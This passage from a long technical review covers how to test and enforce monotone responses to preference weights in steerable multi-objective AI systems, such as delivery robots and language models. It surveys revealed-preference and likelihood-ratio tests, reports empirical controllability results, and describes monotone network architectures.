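Economists use this method to check whether firms maximise profit. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to test data on a firm's demand and supply without assuming a particular formula for its technology. At each observed set of prices, the firm's choice must earn at least as much as every other choice in the data would have. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, explains that any data that meet this condition could have come from a profit-maximising firm with some well-behaved set of feasible plans. For the robot, the weights replace the prices. With 30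 settings there are 870 comparisons, but they need no additional episodes, and the settings don't have to lie on a path.

The test is stricter than the return promise. If the policy had returned (4.2, 5) at (2, 1), the first return would have risen, but the policy would still have failed the test at (1, 1), where those same returns would have scored 9.2. A system that passes every comparison satisfies the return promise at the settings tested, though its scores may be far from the best achievable.

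### The size and pattern of violations

Varian objects to treating such tests as pass or fail. Nobody optimises exactly, so with enough data a statistical test will always reject exact optimisation, even when the departures are trivial. He proposes measuring each violation by the extra profit the firm could have made, as a share of its actual profit, and reporting the individual values, the average or the largest. For the policy at (1, 1), the violation is 8.8/8 − 1, or 10%. He suggests a threshold of 5%, though he says it depends on the problem.

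The shortfall is better reported in points, here 0.8, than as a percentage, because most reward functions, unlike profit, have no natural zero. If the designer added 12 points to the first objective in every run, the policy would behave the same but its shortfall would drop from 10% to 4%. The shortfall in points is also a lower bound on the optimality gap at that setting, so it indicates how large a fall in return could result from training errors at nearby settings.

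The pattern of violations can suggest a cause. Varian notes that if a firm would often have done better with choices it made later, it may have been learning or gaining access to new technology. If most violations in a group of firms involve one firm, that firm may have different technology from the others. Similarly, a robot whose violations all involve one weight vector probably needs more training at that weight vector. If behaviours recorded later in the test keep scoring higher than earlier ones, the tester should check whether the software or the streets changed during the test.

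*Nonparametric Analysis of Technical and Allocative Efficiencies in Production* (Maindiratta and Banker, 1988) extends the method to data that fail the overall test. It identifies the firms whose choices could still be profit-maximising, given what all the firms did. A tester can likewise list the settings at which none of the system's other behaviours would score higher. In the example, the list includes (2, 1) but not (1, 1).

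The tester doesn't need to check longer cycles when the system maximises a plain weighted sum, because a system that passes every individual comparison also passes every sum of them. Longer cycles become necessary if the objective includes a term that the tester can't measure, such as an undisclosed penalty for moving away from a reference model, because that term cancels around a cycle. The tester can treat the settings as points on a network, with a link of length w(i)·(J(i) − J(j)) from each setting i to each other setting j, and use a shortest-path algorithm to look for a cycle with negative total length. For 30 settings this takes about 27,000 elementary steps.

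The total also measures the size of the violation. In the earlier example, where the cycle totals −3 over three settings, the optimality gaps must add up to at least 3, so at least one is 1 or more. A tester who can measure the penalty can more simply treat it as another objective with a fixed negative weight and return to the individual comparisons.

Economists use chains of comparisons in a similar way to study consumers, whose utility they can't observe. Varian describes an index by Sydney Afriat that allows for small mistakes. It counts a bundle of goods as worse than the one the consumer chose only if it was cheaper by more than a set margin. The smallest margin that makes the data consistent measures how far the consumer is from optimising.

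### Testing the distribution of actions

If a policy randomises, the tester can compare the probabilities of its actions as well as its returns. In *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, Bhatt (2025) works out which patterns of choice are consistent with the single-crossing theory. In the model, a decision maker receives a signal about an unseen state of the world, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The analyst knows the true state and how often each action occurs in it, but not the signals or the utility function.

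Susan Athey showed in 2002 that higher signals lead to higher actions if the utility function satisfies single crossing and higher states shift the signals up in the likelihood-ratio order. Bhatt proves that a set of choice frequencies could have come from a decision maker who meets these conditions if and only if the frequencies are in likelihood-ratio order across states. The "only if" direction is intuitive, because higher states produce higher signals, which produce higher actions. For the "if" direction, he constructs a utility function, using Quah and Strulovici's condition on ratios to preserve single crossing when he adds up the differences between neighbouring actions.

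Suppose a tester records the robot's speed in 1,000 runs at each of three crowd levels on the same type of street.

| Pavement | Fast | Medium | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Busy | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Crowded | 100 | 700 | 200 |

From quiet to busy, the frequencies change by factors of 0.5, 1.7 and 2, which increase with caution. From busy to crowded, the factors are 0.33, 1.4 and 1. The likelihood-ratio order fails here because the third factor is smaller than the second, although the crowded distribution still stochastically dominates the busy one. The odds of slow against medium fall from 0.40 to 0.29, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors on a logarithmic scale.

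Apart from sampling error, no combination of a single-crossing payoff and ordered information could produce these frequencies. Bhatt emphasises that the test checks the two conditions jointly, so it can't determine which of them is missing. The robot's payoff may be wrong for dense crowds, or people standing close to the camera may make a dense crowd look less dense. Passing the test shows only that some suitable payoff and information exist, except that with two states and two actions, only a single-crossing payoff can explain data that pass.

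Bhatt's result applies most directly to whether a policy rises with the state. His decision maker is uncertain about the state, whereas a steerable system receives its weights exactly. A tester can still treat the weight settings as the states. A pass then means that the system's action frequencies are consistent with an optimiser that has a noisy but ordered reading of its own weights, but it is not evidence about how the network works. The theorem also assumes that there are at least as many actions as states and that the analyst knows the exact action frequencies in every state. Frequencies estimated from real data therefore need error bars.

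The tester should apply the likelihood-ratio test to each type of situation separately. Suppose that on wide streets a higher safety weight changes the robot's mix of fast and medium driving from 50–50 to 10–90. On narrow streets, it drives at medium speed half the time and slowly the other half at both weights. Each type of street satisfies the likelihood-ratio order. But if the two types are equally common and the tester pools the runs, the higher weight multiplies the probabilities of fast, medium and slow driving by 0.2, 1.4 and 1. The pooled data fail the test because these factors don't rise steadily from fast to slow. First-order stochastic dominance doesn't have this problem, because if it holds for each type of situation, it also holds for the pooled runs.

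If a language model is trained with a penalty for diverging from its reference model, and the reward rises along the chosen scale, the tilting formula implies the likelihood-ratio order for each prompt. A failure on one prompt therefore suggests that training was inexact or that the reward doesn't rise along that scale.

### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests measure how often a system violates monotonicity, but they may miss rare violations, and a single violation disproves a guarantee that covers every input. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. A fleet that makes a million deliveries could still have up to about 1,000 violations.

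Sharma and Wehrheim search for failures more deliberately, in models that make predictions or decisions. In their example, a decision tree that predicts loan size isn't monotone in the length of the applicant's work contract, even though its training data are. For an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars and no children, raising the contract length from 9 to 10 lowers the predicted loan from high to medium.

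Sharma and Wehrheim's method works on a model whose internal structure the tester can't see. The tester feeds the model random inputs, records the outputs and trains a decision tree to imitate it. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then searches for two inputs that violate monotonicity in the tree. The tester tries this pair on the original model. If the pair violates monotonicity there too, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the tester adds the model's outputs for the pair to the training data and retrains the tree. Because retraining is slow, the method first generates many variations of each candidate pair. On 90 models, it found violations more effectively and efficiently than the random methods they compared it with.

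One of those methods, adaptive random testing, is easier to set up. It repeatedly generates a pool of random pairs and picks the one furthest from the pairs already chosen. The distance between two pairs depends on how far apart the inputs in each pair are and where each pair's midpoint lies. For a steerable system, these correspond to the size of the weight change and the region of weight space, so the method spreads its tests over both.

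Search is most practical for the action and distribution promises. The inputs are the weights and a description of the situation, and the output is the robot's speed or its probability of driving slowly. A tester who can read this output directly from the network needs only two evaluations per pair and has no sampling error. The return promise is harder to test because each evaluation may take hundreds of episodes. The tester can screen many pairs with short tests and repeat the worst ones with new seeds. Repeating them is essential because 870 comparisons between equally good behaviours would produce about 44 false alarms at the 5% level. A decision tree also poorly imitates a network that reads camera images or text, so the search works better over the weights and a few measured features, with a fixed set of images or prompts.

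If the solver finds no violation, it has proved that the tree is monotone, but the original model may not be. The number of counterexamples a search finds doesn't indicate how often customers will encounter one, because the search looks for them on purpose.

### What to report

A useful report gives the average return at every setting with its error bar, the largest fall along each path with a confidence bound, and the largest shortfall in the revealed-preference test. It should list the paths, the seeds or prompts, the tolerance and any discarded results. It should include the comparison between distant settings, as evidence that the control has an effect.

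Passing the test shows monotonicity only for the weights and situations tested. The return could still dip between two neighbouring weights. The error bars cover only sampling uncertainty, so they don't account for differences between a simulator and a real street. The test also can't detect injuries that the safety score misses.

The test result also applies only to the trained network that was tested. De las Heras Molins and colleagues train 30 agents for each method and game, then select the best runs by task performance and return before measuring controllability. Their results therefore describe the selected networks, not a typical training run. A manufacturer can reasonably select a network in the same way, but it has to test the one it ships and test again after any retraining.

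## What tests of trained systems have found

Researchers have tested steerable systems in games, resource allocation and text generation. Most controls move behaviour in the intended direction on average, but some have no clear effect and at least one has the opposite effect.

### Three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested agents on Tetris, on a version of Snake with 256 snakes in each world, and on a battle game between two teams of five. They compared a conditioned agent, which takes the weights as an input, with a blind agent, which trains with the same random weights but does not receive them, and with ordinary PPO, which maximises one fixed reward. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each weight and its own return for the conditioned agent, calculated over 30 weight vectors using the best of 30 training runs for each game.

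| Game | Objective | Size of reward | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | up to 1 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Battle game | Gain experience | 0.0017 | 0.74 |
| Battle game | Avoid dying | −1 | 0.52 |
| Battle game | Destroy enemy towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoid collisions | −1 | 0.96 |
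| Snake | Eat food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eat other snakes' remains | 0.01 | −0.66 |

With 30 settings, the 95% interval around a correlation near zero extends about 0.36 on each side, so the results for towers and food are consistent with no response. The interval for remains runs from about −0.82 to −0.39, so that control does work backwards in the selected agent.

The standard measures barely showed this. In the battle game, ordinary PPO had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the conditioned agent, and in Snake it led by 1.17 to 1.02. Its expected utility was also higher in both games, although it can't respond to weights. The conditioned agent led on both measures only in Tetris. Cosine similarity, which does use the weights, was 0.78 for both agents in Snake.

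The hypervolume of 1.33 also suggests that the best behaviour in the battle game depends little on the weights. The researchers rescaled returns to between 0 and 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values, so the largest possible hypervolume is 1.1³, or 1.331. To reach 1.33, PPO must have come within a tenth of the top of the range on all three objectives at once. When one behaviour is nearly the best at everything, an ideal agent barely reacts to its weights, so a correlation near zero for towers isn't necessarily a fault. But the conditioned agent's own hypervolume shows that it was far from ideal.

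The reversed control in Snake is harder to explain. De las Heras Molins and colleagues write that it suggests a problem with reward design, but they did not test this. The reward for eating remains is very small even when remains have most of the weight. With a weight of 0.8 on remains and 0.1 on each of the others, eating remains gives a reward of 0.008, eating food gives 0.01 and a collision gives −0.1. Such small rewards could explain a weak response, but they do not by themselves explain a reversed one.

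The negative correlation could also partly reflect objectives that rise and fall together while the other weights vary freely, but this can't produce a clearly negative correlation for an exact optimiser playing alone. A snake that avoids collisions lives longer and eats more of everything, so moving weight from collisions to remains might reduce both returns. But when the weights are spread evenly, the ratio between the food and collision weights has the same distribution at every weight on remains. For each fixed ratio, the return on remains never falls as its weight rises, so the average over all ratios can't fall either. The correlation could be weak, or slightly negative because the test uses only 30 points, but −0.66 would also require poor optimisation.

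Snake, however, is a multiplayer game. Each test run gives every snake the same weights, so changing the weights also changes how the other snakes behave. This breaks the condition that the same returns must be available at both settings. If longer snakes leave more remains, then giving every snake little reason to eat food would keep them all short and leave less to eat when one dies. Each snake could then be responding correctly while all of them eat fewer remains. This is conjecture, but it would fit with Tetris, the only single-player game, having the most reliable controls. An experiment could test it by changing one snake's weights and keeping the other 255 snakes' weights fixed.

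### Resource allocation

Jiang and colleagues tested four methods on 16 problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. PD-MORL and Envelope Q-learning estimate the value of each action under the given weights. The others are Pareto Set Learning and the authors' own PPO-based method, which trains on smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. They trained each method from five random seeds per problem. Averaging their ordering scores, where 1 is a perfect order and 0.5 means no association, gives:

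| Method | Two objectives (7 problems) | Three to five objectives (9 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-based method | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Pareto Set Learning | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| PD-MORL | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.84 | 0.70 |

With two objectives and normalised weights, setting one weight determines the other. Ties don't lower the score, because the calculation compares each sequence of returns with a sorted copy of itself. A score below 1 therefore means that raising an objective's weight lowered that objective's return somewhere. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.67 on a problem whose objectives oscillate as production rises.

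With more objectives, letting the weights vary freely can lower even a perfect optimiser's score, but this probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The PPO-based method still scored 0.89 with 20 objectives in a simpler test, where each objective depended on its own product and always rose with output. The complexity of the problems therefore seems to matter more than the number of weights.

Methods that found good solutions were often not the ones that gave good control. On one problem, Pareto Set Learning reached 92% of the ideal hypervolume with an ordering score of 0.65, while the PPO-based method reached 90% with a score of 0.92. On a problem with sparse rewards and a non-convex frontier, the PPO-based method reached only 28% of the ideal hypervolume but had an ordering score of 0.96. The authors caution that results varied a lot between seeds on the hardest problems, so small differences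 between methods mean little.

The conflict was sharpest on three larger problems with 100 demands, 100 resources and five objectives. Jiang and colleagues gave their PPO-based method either a plain network or a graph network, which processes the links between demands and resources directly. They built one graph network that pools information by taking averages and maxima, and another that uses attention, a learned way of deciding which parts of the graph matter most. These are the results on problem 6c:

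| Network | Hypervolume (millions) | Ordering score | Solutions not dominated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 7.9 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Graph, averages and maxima | 25.2 | 0.63 | 14% |
| Graph, attention | 33.7 | 0.54 | 15% |

On the other two large problems, hypervolume and ordering score again ranked the three networks in opposite orders. An ordering score of 0.54 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.08, so a developer who picked the network with the best hypervolume would have shipped a system whose controls hardly work.

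The attention network receives the weights at several points, and its allocation changes with them. A deterministic policy that ignored the weights would produce the same allocation every time, so none of its solutions would dominate another and the last column would be 100%. The attention network's figure is 15%, which means that for most weight vectors it produces a better allocation under some other weight vector, one that is at least as good on all five objectives and strictly better on at least one. All three networks are therefore far from optimal. The authors suggest that attention improves coverage but makes the network follow each weight less closely, and that the plain network may find poorer solutions that match the weights better. They did not test either idea.

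### Language models trained on weights

A study by He and colleagues compared their single model, which takes the weights in its prompt, with three alternatives. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes one model on examples and puts reward values in the prompt. MORLHF trains a separate model for each of five weight vectors. Rewarded Soups trains one model per reward and blends their parameters. The table gives Kendall's correlation between the weights and the balance of rewards.

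| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues' model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| MORLHF | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The model clearly beats RiC but only ties with MORLHF. MORLHF had an easier test because it was run at five widely spaced settings, which offer fewer chances of a reversal. The model scored 1.00 on all four sets of random weights that it had not seen in training, while RiC scored between 0.6 and 1.00.

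A perfect score here doesn't prove that each reward rises with its own weight, because the score is based on ranking an angle that measures how far the average rewards lean towards one objective or the other. In the earlier example with three possible responses and a penalty for leaving the reference model, moving all the weight from r2 to r1 lowered expected r1 from 2.76 to 2.64 and expected r2 from 2.65 to 2.38. The angle still moved towards r1, so this measure would count the change as correct.

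Their test with three objectives does compare each reward with its own weight. Over eleven weight vectors, the correlations were 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 for RiC. The other weights vary freely here too, so not all of the shortfall from 1 is error. For harmlessness, a correlation over the four vectors that keep the other two weights equal, from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0), would avoid this problem, but the paper reports only the correlation over all eleven.

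He and colleagues also tested which part of their training objective produces the correct order. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for harmlessness and helpfulness, removing one part at a time. Kendall's correlation was 0.96 with the full objective and 0.56 with the weighted sum alone. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so one pair was in the wrong order with the full objective and 12 were with the weighted sum alone. Training only on the term that keeps rewards close to the requested weights put 27 pairs in the wrong order, about as many as chance would produce.

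The extra term therefore made a large difference to the order, but only when combined with the weighted sum. The test somewhat favours the extra term, because the term rewards the model for matching a requested balance and the angle measures balance.

### Requests in words

Most users steer a language model by asking for what they want. The theorems about weights in an objective don't cover a request such as "much more formal", because it describes a change in the text rather than a weight. But it raises the same practical question of whether the text changes as the user intended.

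Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, novels and television synopses. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. Each request specified how much to change three of these features, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same. The main test had 2,048 requests based on 64 texts, chosen so that rare combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

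They measured steering error, which is the distance between the requested scores and the scores of the rewritten text. They also measured miscalibration, the part of that error along the requested direction as a share of the requested change, and orthogonality, the share of the text's actual movement at right angles to the request.

The median steering error was 0.45 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.43 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.77 for choosing scores at random. Larger models judged the size of a change better, with median miscalibration falling from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version. But even the best model had a median orthogonality of 0.72, which corresponds to moving at least 46 degrees away from the requested direction. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

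Many of the unrequested changes followed a pattern. When a request asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make the text more formal as well. It also did worse on requests that went against this pattern, such as harder but less formal text. Its median error was 0.54 on those requests, compared with 0.40 on requests to move both features the same way. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models tested also did worse on requests that went against the pattern.

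This resembles the covariance rule for fine-tuned models, under which raising one reward also raises any feature that tends to accompany it. But the models may not just be reproducing associations in ordinary text. In a preliminary analysis of one model, many of the correlations between features in the source texts changed sign after Chang and colleagues removed the effects of the source text and the instruction.

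The study doesn't show how often a request has the opposite of its intended effect, because none of the three measures records the sign of an error. A miscalibration above 1 could mean that the text moved the wrong way or more than twice as far as the user asked.

More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left large side effects. Choosing the best of several attempts worked better. The best of four attempts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a lower median error than a single attempt from any model in the study, but each further doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.03.

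Reinforcement learning helped more. Chang and colleagues trained the small Llama model to change either reading difficulty or formality without changing the other, penalizing it for steering error. Average error on new texts fell from 0.30 to 0.12. Before training, the model avoided side effects in 13% of cases by returning the text unchanged, but after training it never did this.

The authors also report that training reduced the difference in orthogonality between requests that follow the usual association and those that go against it from 0.114 to 0.005. The difference shrank mainly because orthogonality worsened for the easier requests, which follow the association, from 0.216 to 0.322. For the difficult requests, it improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

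### Steering strength

Developers can also steer a language model by changing its internal calculations, with a strength setting that scales the change. This setting isn't a weight in an objective that the model maximises over whole responses, so the earlier theorems don't determine the direction in which the text changes as the strength rises.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied three such methods on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. One method adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Another changes some of the model's parameters directly, and the third changes them through LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction. For each prompt, the researchers compared the probability of an answer that expresses a concept, such as power-seeking, with that of a matching answer that doesn't.

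As steering strength increased from zero, the log-odds of the answer that expresses the concept rose roughly linearly, then more slowly, then levelled off. The combined probability of the two answers, which the authors use to measure whether the model can still produce a valid response, peaked near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. They suggest that strong steering pushes activations outside the range the model learned to handle. Curves based on this idea fit the data well, though other explanations could produce similar curves.

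Together, these trends can produce an inverted U, in which the proportion of responses that are valid and express the concept rises and then falls as strength increases. Suppose that, at four increasing strengths, the chance that a response expresses the concept is 50%, 80%, 90% and 92%, while the chance that it is valid is 90%, 85%, 60% and 30%. If the two are independent, as the authors assume, the proportion of responses that meet both conditions is 45%, 68%, 54% and 28%. A user who turned the control up from the third setting to get more of the concept would get fewer valid responses that express it.

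In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as they steered reading level more strongly. Their method works on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. At each step, it adds a fixed bias to the logits of plausible tokens that are typical of the target level. The researchers measured accuracy by having GPT-4o classify the text as elementary, intermediate or advanced. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the method reached 85% accuracy, compared with 37% for prompting. Accuracy peaked at a bias of 1.5 and fell at higher settings, which they describe as a trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

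For a single token, the bias does have a monotone effect. If the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 20%, a bias of 1.5 raises it to 53% and a bias of 3 raises it to 83%. These figures follow from the tilting formula, with a reward of 1 for each favoured token. The guarantee covers the choice of the next token but not the reading level of the finished text, because each choice also changes which tokens are plausible later.

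### Which conditions failed

Most of these failures can be matched to a condition that the guarantees need, though the evidence for the match varies.

| Condition that failed | Example | Status of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimisation close to exact | Dominated allocations on the large graphs | Follows from the measurements |
| Enough capacity or training for one network to serve all weights | Reversed pairs under the weighted sum in He and colleagues' test | Conjecture |
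| Policy uses its weights | Blind agent and ordinary PPO | True by design |
| Trade-offs change gradually | Fishing and gathering wood | Follows from the known frontier |
| Rewards of comparable size | Remains in Snake | Conjecture |
| Same returns available at both settings | Snakes that all change weights together | Conjecture |
| Trained reward matches the measured behaviour | Side effects in rewritten text | Tested by changing the reward |

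The evidence about sharing one network comes from comparing two of He and colleagues' results, both of which used PPO on a weighted sum of harmlessness and helpfulness. Models trained separately for five weight vectors had no pairs in the wrong order, while a single model shared across weight vectors had 12 out of 55. This difference would be expected if training for one weight vector interferes with training for another. But the two results also used different base models, and the single model was tested at more closely spaced settings, where reversals are more likely. A proper test would train separate and shared networks from the same base model, using the same weight vectors and total amount of training.

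The fishing task shows that a control can look broken when the optimiser is working correctly. He and colleagues' agent spends 200 steps fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success at each step, so every way of dividing its time yields about 100 items in total. Under a weighted sum, the best plan is to spend every step gathering wood if wood has more than half the weight, and every step fishing if it has less than half. The weak monotonicity guarantee holds, but the control acts as a switch at 0.5. He and colleagues report that agents trained on a weighted sum failed to follow the weights and that one objective often dominated the other. Better training wouldn't remove the switch, but a different objective can, and the model trained on He and colleagues' objective did produce intermediate mixtures.

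Unequal reward sizes are a long-standing problem. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vacuuming robot whose rewards measure area cleaned in square feet and power use in kilowatt-hours. Its designers may know which objective matters more but still have to find suitable weights by trial and error. For an exact optimiser, the difference in scale makes the weights hard to interpret, but the monotonicity guarantee for returns still holds.

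Reward scale matters more for a trained network because the same optimality gap allows a much larger failure on an objective with small rewards. With gaps of 0.05 and a weight increase of 0.5, the earlier bound allows the return on the objective whose weight rises to fall by 0.2. In Snake, that is a fifth of the penalty for one collision, but as much as the reward for eating remains 20 times.

The three games give mixed support to this explanation. In Tetris and Snake, objectives with larger rewards have higher correlations. In the battle game the order is reversed, and control is most reliable for experience, which has the smallest reward. Agents may gain experience so often that the total reward is large even though each reward is small. Retraining the same agents with rescaled rewards would separate the effect of reward size from that of frequency.

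The best-tested cause is a mismatch between the reward and the behaviour that someone later measures. Chang and colleagues trained their small Llama model with three different rewards:

| Training reward | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Penalise miscalibration only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Penalise orthogonality only | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Penalise full steering error | 0.29 | 0.16 |

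Side effects more than doubled when the reward left them out. When the reward counted only side effects, the model became worse at making the requested change than it had been before training. Only the reward differed between the trained versions, so it probably caused these differences.

A reward can also include the right features but measure them badly. In one example from the same study, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal and added filler words. The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, and the reading-difficulty score, which is calculated from words per sentence and syllables per word, rose by 2.7 school grades. This counted as a side effect, although many readers would find the chattier version no harder to read.

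He and colleagues' examples include a similar mismatch. They asked their model which superpower it would not want. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed some common superpowers and said goodbye, but with all the weight on harmlessness, it answered the question. One exchange doesn't establish a pattern, but the correlations couldn't reveal one even if it were common, because the researchers measured helpfulness with a reward model instead of human ratings.

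## How to build monotonicity into a system

Testing can reveal that a control works backwards, but the developer then has to fix it. Some designs instead rule out certain reversals in advance by constraining either the network itself or how the system chooses among behaviours the developer has already measured.

### Networks that are monotone in chosen inputs

Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds the products, and applies a fixed function called an activation to each sum. Engineers usually call these numbers weights, but "parameters" avoids confusion with the weights on objectives. If no parameter is negative and the activation never falls as its input rises, raising an input to the network can't lower the output, because a chain of non-decreasing steps is non-decreasing.

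A designer can constrain some inputs and leave others free. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana in which the designer marks each input with 1, −1 or 0 in the first layer, and all later layers use non-negative parameters. The output never decreases when an input marked 1 increases, and never increases when an input marked −1 increases. An input marked 0 can move the output in either direction. If the output is the robot's level of caution, the designer could mark the safety weight with 1, the economy weight with −1 and the camera features with 0.

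The most popular activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that a ReLU network with non-negative parameters can represent only convex functions, whose slope never falls. With such a network, the robot's caution could respond more and more strongly to the safety weight but could never level off. S-shaped activations avoid this limit but are harder to train. Sartor and colleagues instead alternate ReLU with its mirror image, −ReLU(−x), which levels off at the top rather than the bottom, and prove that four such layers can approximate any monotone function.

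Min-max networks compute many linear functions with non-negative slopes, divide them into groups, and take the maximum within each group and then the minimum across groups. The minimum lets the response level off. For example, the smaller of 2w and 0.5 + 0.2w rises steeply at first and then slowly. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) inserts small monotone networks between the maximum and the minimum, and proves that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes.

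Lattice networks store output values at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. Training keeps the stored values from decreasing as any monotone input increases. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), developers have deployed lattice networks in production ranking systems. Even with two grid points per input, a lattice with 20 inputs needs over a million stored values, so larger designs combine many small lattices.

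Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, limit how steeply a network can change and then add a rising term. Let g be a network whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ. Then

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone inputs)

has a slope between 0 and 2λ in each monotone input. Physicists on the LHCb experiment at CERN use this design to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. On a robot, the limit on slopes would also apply to the camera features, so the designer might have to scale them up to let caution change sharply when a pedestrian appears.

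*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the same design, notes that the output is guaranteed to rise only if all other inputs stay constant. Normalised weights break this condition, because raising the safety weight lowers at least one other weight. With three objectives, the designer can give the network the safety weight as one input and economy's share of the remaining weight as another. A slider that raises the safety weight and shrinks the others in proportion then changes only the first input. If every objective needs its own control, the network can take the unnormalised weights instead.

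No published system appears to have used any of these designs for preference weights. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) enforces monotonicity in parts of a language model, but does so for robustness. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies whether training on a comparison between two responses makes the preferred one more likely, which is a different property.

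### What the constraint costs

Most monotone designs perform about equally well on standard benchmarks, where a network predicts an outcome from a table of data. Sartor and colleagues compared nine methods for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and accuracy ranged only from 67.8% to 69.5%. The range was wider for heart disease, from 75% for a min-max network to 94% for their own design. The networks can also be very small. On the reoffending data, Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% with 37 parameters, compared with 68.8% for a certified network with 23,112. These results may not carry over to a steerable robot, whose training data change as its behaviour changes.

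If the true relationship is monotone, the constraint can improve accuracy. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, fitted networks to random increasing polynomials with six inputs. An unconstrained network that learns a curve for each connection overfitted, with a median squared error of about 16,000, compared with 0.05 for the monotone version.

Krasnov and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a monotone network needs at most twice as many output features as an unrestricted one to separate the same groups of data points. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that some monotone functions need exponentially larger networks if no parameter can be negative. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the number of output features and the second concerns the size of the whole network.

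A monotonicity constraint can reduce performance only by a limited amount, because a network that ignores an input is automatically monotone in it. The best monotone network is therefore at least as good as the best network that ignores the input. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, turns this into a test. For a steerable system, the test compares the monotone policy with one that doesn't receive the weights, like the blind agent that de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained. If the monotone policy has a lower average weighted score than the blind one, and the difference isn't just noise, the cause is the training, not the constraint.

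A small loss in performance doesn't show that the designer chose the right direction for a constraint. In Kriuk's experiments on predicting wildfire severity, the same constraint on weather inputs lowered accuracy by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 when location was also an input, and by 0.35 when it wasn't. Location could largely replace the weather data, so constraining the weather inputs mattered less. Similarly, if one behaviour is nearly the best for every weight vector, as seemed to be the case in the battle game, even a constraint in the wrong direction would reduce performance only slightly.

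### A policy head for ordered actions

The head of a policy network, its final part, turns internal features into action probabilities. It usually computes a logit for each action and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. A robot can become less cautious as the safety weight increases even if every logit rises. For example, suppose the robot can only drive slowly or fast. If the logit for driving slowly rises by 1 and the logit for driving fast rises by 2, the robot becomes more likely to drive fast.

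If the actions are numbered from least to most cautious and ℓ_k is the logit of action k, monotonicity depends on the differences between neighbouring logits, d_k = ℓ_k − ℓ_(k−1). The head sets the first logit to zero, computes each d_k with a network that is monotone in the safety weight and unrestricted in the situation, and adds up the differences to get the other logits.

Suppose the weight rises from w to w'. The ratio of action k's new probability to its old one is exp(d_k(w') − d_k(w)) times the same ratio for action k − 1. That factor is at least 1, so the ratio never falls as actions become more cautious, which means the new distribution is higher in the likelihood-ratio order. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the ratio can't be above 1 for every action or below 1 for every action. It is therefore at most 1 up to some level of caution and at least 1 beyond it. Probability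 moves from less cautious to more cautious actions, so the new distribution stochastically dominates the old one.

For example, suppose the robot drives fast, at medium speed or slowly with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The odds are 0.6 for medium against fast and 0.67 for slow against medium. If a higher safety weight raises both odds to 1, each speed has a probability of 1/3, and the ratios of new to old probabilities are 0.67 for fast, 1.11 for medium and 1.67 for slow.

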